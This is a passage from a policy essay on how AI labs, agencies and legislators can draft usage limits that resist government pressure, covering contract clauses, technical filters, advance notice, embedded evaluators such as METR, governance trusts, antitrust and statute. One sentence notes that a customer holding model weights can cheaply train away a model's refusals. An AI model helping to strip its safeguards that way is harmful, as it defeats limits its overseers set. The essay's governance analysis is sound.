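Apple may have made a concession of this kind. Reuters reported in January 2020 that about two years earlier, Apple had dropped a plan to let users fully encrypt their iCloud backups after the FBI objected. Reuters could not establish that the objection was the reason, and Apple introduced the option in December 2022. If the objection was the reason, the company best known for refusing the FBI gave way to it privately within about two years of that refusal. Because such concessions can stay private, the public record probably makes resistance look more common than it is.

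Concessions may look less durable than they are, because a deal that both sides keep for thirty years produces no scandal, lawsuit or congressional letter.

Six cases are also too few to separate the possible causes. Apple had a public court, a limit built into its product and little dependence on government sales, and any of these might have been enough to explain its outcome. The governments also wanted different things. Kennedy wanted a single price increase withdrawn, while the Chinese authorities wanted permanent obedience, so four years of compliance counts as a failure for the Chinese authorities but would have been a success for Kennedy.

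The law firms' case is the most similar to an AI lab's, and it is still unresolved. If the D.C. Circuit upholds the rulings won by the four firms that sued, the nine firms that made pledges could cite its decision to argue that the threat behind those pledges was illegal. They could then stop the pledged work and see whether the president responds, which none of them is known to have tried.

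## How to write a commitment that is hard to undo

A drafter at a lab, an agency or a legislature can write a commitment so that dropping it takes time, attracts notice and requires the consent of someone who was not under pressure. Precise wording also helps, because it lets outsiders check whether the parties are keeping their word. But no wording can stop a determined government from ending a contract or passing a new law.

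### Naming the forbidden use

The easiest way to make a commitment hard to undo is to state plainly in the contract what the customer may not do. For example, if the contract bans tracking people in the United States with purchased location data, an official who wants to remove the ban has to persuade the lab or end the contract. The most likely failure is that the customer quietly reads "tracking" narrowly. Definitions and a few worked examples in an annex make that harder, because the customer would have to explain why its use differs from an example it had signed.

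Some buyers will accept a limit only if it refers to existing law or policy. With these buyers, the drafter should cite the version by date, attach a copy and state that later, looser versions do not apply. Federal contracts already cite standard clauses by month and year, and revising a clause does not usually change a signed contract.

Oil and mining companies have long asked foreign governments for "stabilisation clauses" with a similar purpose. Some clauses are meant to freeze the law, while others let the government change it if it compensates the company. An American lab is more likely to be able to enforce the second kind, because courts applying *Winstar* treat a promise to pay differently from a promise not to legislate. Compensation makes it more expensive for the government to change the law, but it does not restore the limit that the change removed.

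### Building the limit into the product

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: training, safeguards that can sometimes intervene in real time, and the usage policy. Anthropic's two limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude relied on the usage policy because the military version's safeguard could not intervene.

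A lab can restore the second layer by running the model on servers it controls, with a filter that blocks the forbidden use, or by leaving out a connection the use would need, such as one to a bulk location database. Officials then need engineering work as well as a favourable legal opinion to get around the limit. The lab can still remove the filter under pressure, and a customer that holds a copy of the model's weights can train away its refusals at little cost.

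Technical control also carries a risk, because a lab that really could switch off a military model would give officials a better reason to exclude the lab than they had with Anthropic. The Pentagon feared that Anthropic might interfere with Claude, and the D.C. Circuit majority counted even ordinary training as manipulation.

The drafter can reduce this risk by fixing the limits at delivery, listing them in an annex and requiring both sides' consent to any later change. The Pentagon could also add the agreed refusals to the tests it already runs on each new model. Commanders would then know in advance what the model will not do, and the tests might reveal an undisclosed change in the next version. Breaches during use would appear only in the logs, so a security-cleared person outside the unit using the model must be able to read those logs.

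### Notice before a change

Under both Anthropic's safety policy and California's law, the public might not learn of a change until after the company has made it. Sixty days' advance notice would let staff, customers and legislators object while the company could still easily drop the change.

The government can also give notice of policy changes. Since December 2023, federal law has required the defence secretary to tell congressional defence committees within 30 days after changing Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. A lab whose weapons limit depends on that directive should ask for advance notice of any change and the right to leave the agreement.

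A notice duty needs a penalty. Under a 1988 federal law, a large employer that closes a plant without 60 days' warning can owe its workers pay for the missing days. An AI contract could use a simpler penalty and keep the old limit in force until 60 days after the parties publish the new text, so that a secret amendment would have no effect. A lab might avoid the duty by calling a change a "clarification", so the duty should cover every edit to the list of forbidden uses except urgent ones that tighten the limits.

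### Outside assessors

An assessor working inside a lab can see things that the lab's published policies don't show. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the team's findings. Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into them.

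That last power mattered in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers who cannot check the reasoning still know roughly how much they are taking on trust.

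A drafter who wants failures to be visible needs an assessor who can publish findings that are awkward for the company. METR has already published one about Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

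Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under weaker terms. Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, and did neither. They had seen only the company's internal risk report, so their text probably contained less that Anthropic would want to protect. Deeper access gives a lab more reasons to redact, so whoever drafts a commitment has to negotiate access and publication together.

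In November, OpenAI made its own arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week project. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves its staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which could include the most capable ones. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused, and its unredacted findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

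Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI cannot demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm it. Mowshowitz, who reports these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), thinks the programme plausibly meets the Accord but does not provide the "employee-level access" that Altman pledged on 12 September.

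Nobody had defined that phrase. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Whoever drafts the next commitment can avoid this dispute by listing which systems an assessor may open and which staff it may interview without permission.

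The lab can still end the arrangement. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has and because METR's staff have close social ties to AI companies. Anthropic has compared the team to the examiners who work inside banks, but those examiners' authority is protected by law. A contract can provide some of that protection by fixing the assessor's term, allowing dismissal only for listed reasons and letting the assessor announce that it has lost access. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

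Assessors are also limited in what they can verify. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that labs do not yet make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. A drafter should therefore start with factual questions, such as whether the lab ran every test in its policy before release. It is still worth asking an assessor whether the model is safe, but the answer would be a poor condition for a contract.

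### Who controls the company

A company can give some power over its decisions to people who will not profit from dropping a limit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh its mission and the people it affects alongside shareholders' returns. It also added a trust, which Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) helped design as the company's lawyers and describe in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Five trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect one of five directors at first and eventually three. They choose their own successors and receive advance notice of certain major decisions. Anthropic says the arrangement insulates them from any financial interest in the company.

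A large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent, though the required majority grows over time. The company and groups of large, long-standing shareholders can enforce the Trust's terms. A member of the public who thought the trustees were neglecting their duty would probably have no case.

*Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the Harvard scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter consider the shareholders' override a strength. They argue that guardians whom nobody can remove may overreach and damage their own cause. In 2021 the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's refused to renew the ice-cream maker's Israeli licence. Its parent, Unilever, overrode them and gave the licensee permanent rights. In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman, but nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened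 to leave. He returned, and the directors most concerned with safety lost their seats.

These structures mainly restrain investors and managers. Trustees cannot stop the Pentagon from blacklisting a company, but they can elect directors who would accept the lost revenue. A shareholder vote to abolish the Trust would be hard to hide, but it would be much harder to notice if trustees kept their powers and elected directors who never objected to anything.

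### The same clause at several labs

If every lab used the same clause, the government could not switch to a less restrictive supplier. A lab that dropped the clause would also stand out, if its contract was public.

Competing labs that agree on a commitment may break antitrust law. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), defence lawyers in Washington, D.C. had jointly refused court-appointed work until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held the boycott illegal, even though its target was a government and the lawyers argued that better pay would protect their clients' rights. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that such bidding would lead to dangerous work. The Court rejected public safety as a defence for suppressing competition.

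Labs that agreed on forbidden uses would have a better argument than the lawyers, who agreed on fees, but a joint refusal to supply the Pentagon is still too similar to the lawyers' boycott to be safe. It is safer for one lab to publish its clause and for others to decide separately whether to copy it. Labs may also lobby Congress together for a law, or ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a proposed agreement. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act provides an antitrust defence for some voluntary agreements among companies, but only with the government's approval. That could suit shared safety controls under the Accord, but it would not help with a limit that the Pentagon opposes.

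### Statute

Congress can bind the Pentagon and all its suppliers at once by statute, so no lab gains by yielding to government pressure. A president cannot cancel a statute by order. Repeal normally takes a majority in the House, 60 votes to end debate in the Senate and the president's signature. The limit is harder to undo in permanent law, because a restriction in an annual spending bill usually lapses unless Congress renews it.

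Officials can also weaken a statute without changing its text, by interpreting it broadly in secret. From 2006 the government used a law that let it obtain records "relevant" to terrorism investigations to collect data on most Americans' phone calls. A secret court accepted this reading, and the public learned of it only in 2013. A federal appeals court rejected it in 2015. A statute on AI surveillance should therefore require officials to publish their important legal interpretations.

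A commitment should also be enforceable by someone who will know if it is breached. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court held that people who feared secret surveillance could not sue because they could not show that it would reach them. An inspector general with access to the logs could see whether a breach had occurred, though a president can dismiss inspectors general.

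### An agreed exit

The president set the terms of Anthropic's exit in a social media post. A contract can set exit terms in advance. A standard federal clause requires some service contractors to help a successor for up to 90 days. The Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude, so an AI contract should allow a longer handover and keep the price and usage limits unchanged until it ends.

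The parties could also record that openly insisting on a limit is not evidence of sabotage. An official could still designate the lab, but would have to explain to a judge why the government had changed its view. The lab gives up some bargaining power by agreeing to an easy exit, because the government can then replace it more easily. But officials can no longer excuse compulsion by arguing that an abrupt withdrawal would endanger troops.

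### Whether to go public

A lab can use most of these devices quietly, but publicity makes retreat harder because staff and customers will remember the promise. Publicity can also bring legal protection. Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic largely because officials had punished it for criticising them, and a company that had stayed silent would have had little speech for the court to protect.

Publicity may also provoke the punishment, as Michael's memo suggests, and officials find it harder to concede in private to a company that has criticised them in public. The best compromise is probably to publish the limit and the reasons for it before negotiations start, then keep the bargaining confidential. Even confidential letters should be fit for a judge to read. On 15 January Amodei emailed the Pentagon that his proposals came from knowledge of how the models behave, "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's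 expertise, and the email later helped Anthropic's case.

### One clause in three drafts

Suppose an agency sends a lab this invented clause:

> The system is not intended for domestic surveillance, and the agency shall use it in accordance with applicable law.

The first half states an intention, and the second repeats a duty that the agency already has. A better draft names the act:

> The agency shall not use the system to track or profile a person in the United States, including with purchased data, unless that person has consented or a court has approved the surveillance.

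The clause now forbids something the law allows. The exceptions matter to the agency because an officer with a court order does not have to ask the lab for permission. The exception for consent allows security-clearance checks.

The second change protects the limit from later law and quiet amendment:

> This limit applies even if the law permits the use, now or later. No change takes effect until 60 days after the parties publish its full text.

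An official can no longer loosen the clause by rewriting a policy, and a lab under pressure gains two months for others to object. If the contract is classified, this clause has to be in an unclassified annex.

The third change deals with detection and what happens next:

> An independent, security-cleared assessor shall examine the usage logs each quarter and publish whether the agency has kept to this limit. If the assessor finds a breach, the supplier may suspend the function involved. Either party may end this agreement on six months' notice, but the limit applies until the agency's use ends.

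The lab no longer has to discover a breach on its own or wait years for a court. The agency will resist the right to suspend most strongly, because it is close to the veto Hegseth objected to. As a fallback, the parties could allow suspension only after the agency's inspector general confirms the breach. They would also need a type of agreement that permits suspension, such as an "other transaction". The current Pentagon would probably refuse all three drafts, but a civilian agency might accept the first two.

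### Who should be able to lift a limit

Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people should decide the military's destiny, "not unelected tech executives". This is a serious objection to any limit designed to survive pressure, because voters cannot remove a lab's directors, and a private restriction could stay in place even after a candidate wins an election by promising the opposite.

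One reply is that a contract governs a single product. The government can buy another model or build its own, and a company's refusal to sell something does not make it illegal. But this reply is less convincing when the commitment is stronger. If one lab has the only adequate model, or every lab adopts the same clause, a few executives may in effect forbid what the legislature allows.

A drafter can meet the objection by providing that the limit ends if Congress passes a law that names the forbidden use and authorises it. Lifting the limit would then take a public vote by elected representatives, not just a memorandum from the defence secretary. The Pentagon might answer that Congress has already permitted whatever it has not banned. But that treats Congress's silence as a decision, even on uses that were impossible when it wrote the law, such as assembling millions of people's data with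 a language model. If Congress did authorise the use, a lab that still objected could use its agreed exit.

The other objection is that a commitment nobody can revise may preserve a mistake. Anthropic's case against lethal autonomous warfare rested on Claude's unreliability, which may not last. A limit of that kind should end when a model passes named tests run by an independent body. No performance test should end the surveillance limit, because a more capable model makes mass surveillance easier. A regular review would suit it better. The drafter must decide what happens if the review ends in deadlock, because if the limit lapses by default, the side that wants it gone can end it by refusing to agree.

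The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines shows both the value and the weakness of a slow exit. A state can leave on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the notice runs out, it remains bound until the fighting ends. Five European countries that border Russia left between December 2025 and February 2026, openly, with time for public debate, and without breaking the treaty. But the wartime rule also gave them a reason to leave before any war began. A lab that bars changes to a commitment during a crisis should expect a customer who sees a crisis coming to seek a way out before it starts.
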